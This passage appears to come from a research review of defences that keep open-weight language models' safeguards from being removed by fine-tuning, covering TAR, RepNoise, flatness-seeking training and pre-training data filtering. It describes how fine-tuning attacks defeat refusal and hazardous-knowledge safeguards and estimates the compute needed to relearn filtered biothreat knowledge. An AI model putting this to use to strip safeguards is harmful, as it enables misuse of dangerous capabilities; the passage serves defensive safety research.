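Like SAM, TAR ignores how the attacked copy would shift as the original weights move. But it follows the attacker's loss for many steps, which a measure of curvature around the released weights can't do. A model with a narrow safety basin could still resist these attacks if training moved its weights in a direction that didn't help the attacker. In the original tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, safeguards on hazardous knowledge survived attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Refusal safeguards improved less.

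Later tests were less favourable. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that the results depended on details such as the random seed and the order of the training data, and that small changes to the fine-tuning set-up could defeat protection that had looked durable. They recommended that developers claim protection only against clearly defined attacks. Further tests in 2026 broke leading defences with simple changes to the attack.

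Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning is more durable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the pre-training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as defences added after pre-training. The filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

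The resistance that comes from filtering training data doesn't require a wide basin. Ordinary safety training leaves the knowledge in the model, so a small weight change can restore access to it. After filtering, no nearby setting of the weights is likely to contain the missing knowledge, so the attacker has to teach it to the model. A posterior computed from a safety loss would not measure this difference, because it describes how easily the model's current replies change, not how much the model would have to learn.

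Training a model of 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens still takes only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly nine hours on one H100 GPU at 40% of its peak speed. Finding suitable text and knowing how to use it may be harder. After filtering, the models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Filtering would also do little about harmful requests that need no specialised knowledge, such as writing abuse.

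Flatness-seeking training has therefore helped most clearly against forgetting after benign fine-tuning in a 127-million-weight model, and against small relearning attacks on removed knowledge. In models with seven or eight billion weights, ASAM reduced the early loss of refusals when the person doing the benign fine-tuning used it, but the benefit was usually smaller with 5,000 examples. The gains under weight noise and rounding were only a few percentage points and may have had other causes. No experiment described here shows that a flatter safety loss makes refusals withstand a determined attacker. A convincing test would need to compare models that differ in sharpness but have the same logit margins, weight sizes and safety data, and attack them with enough settings and random seeds to estimate the least effort a successful attack requires.
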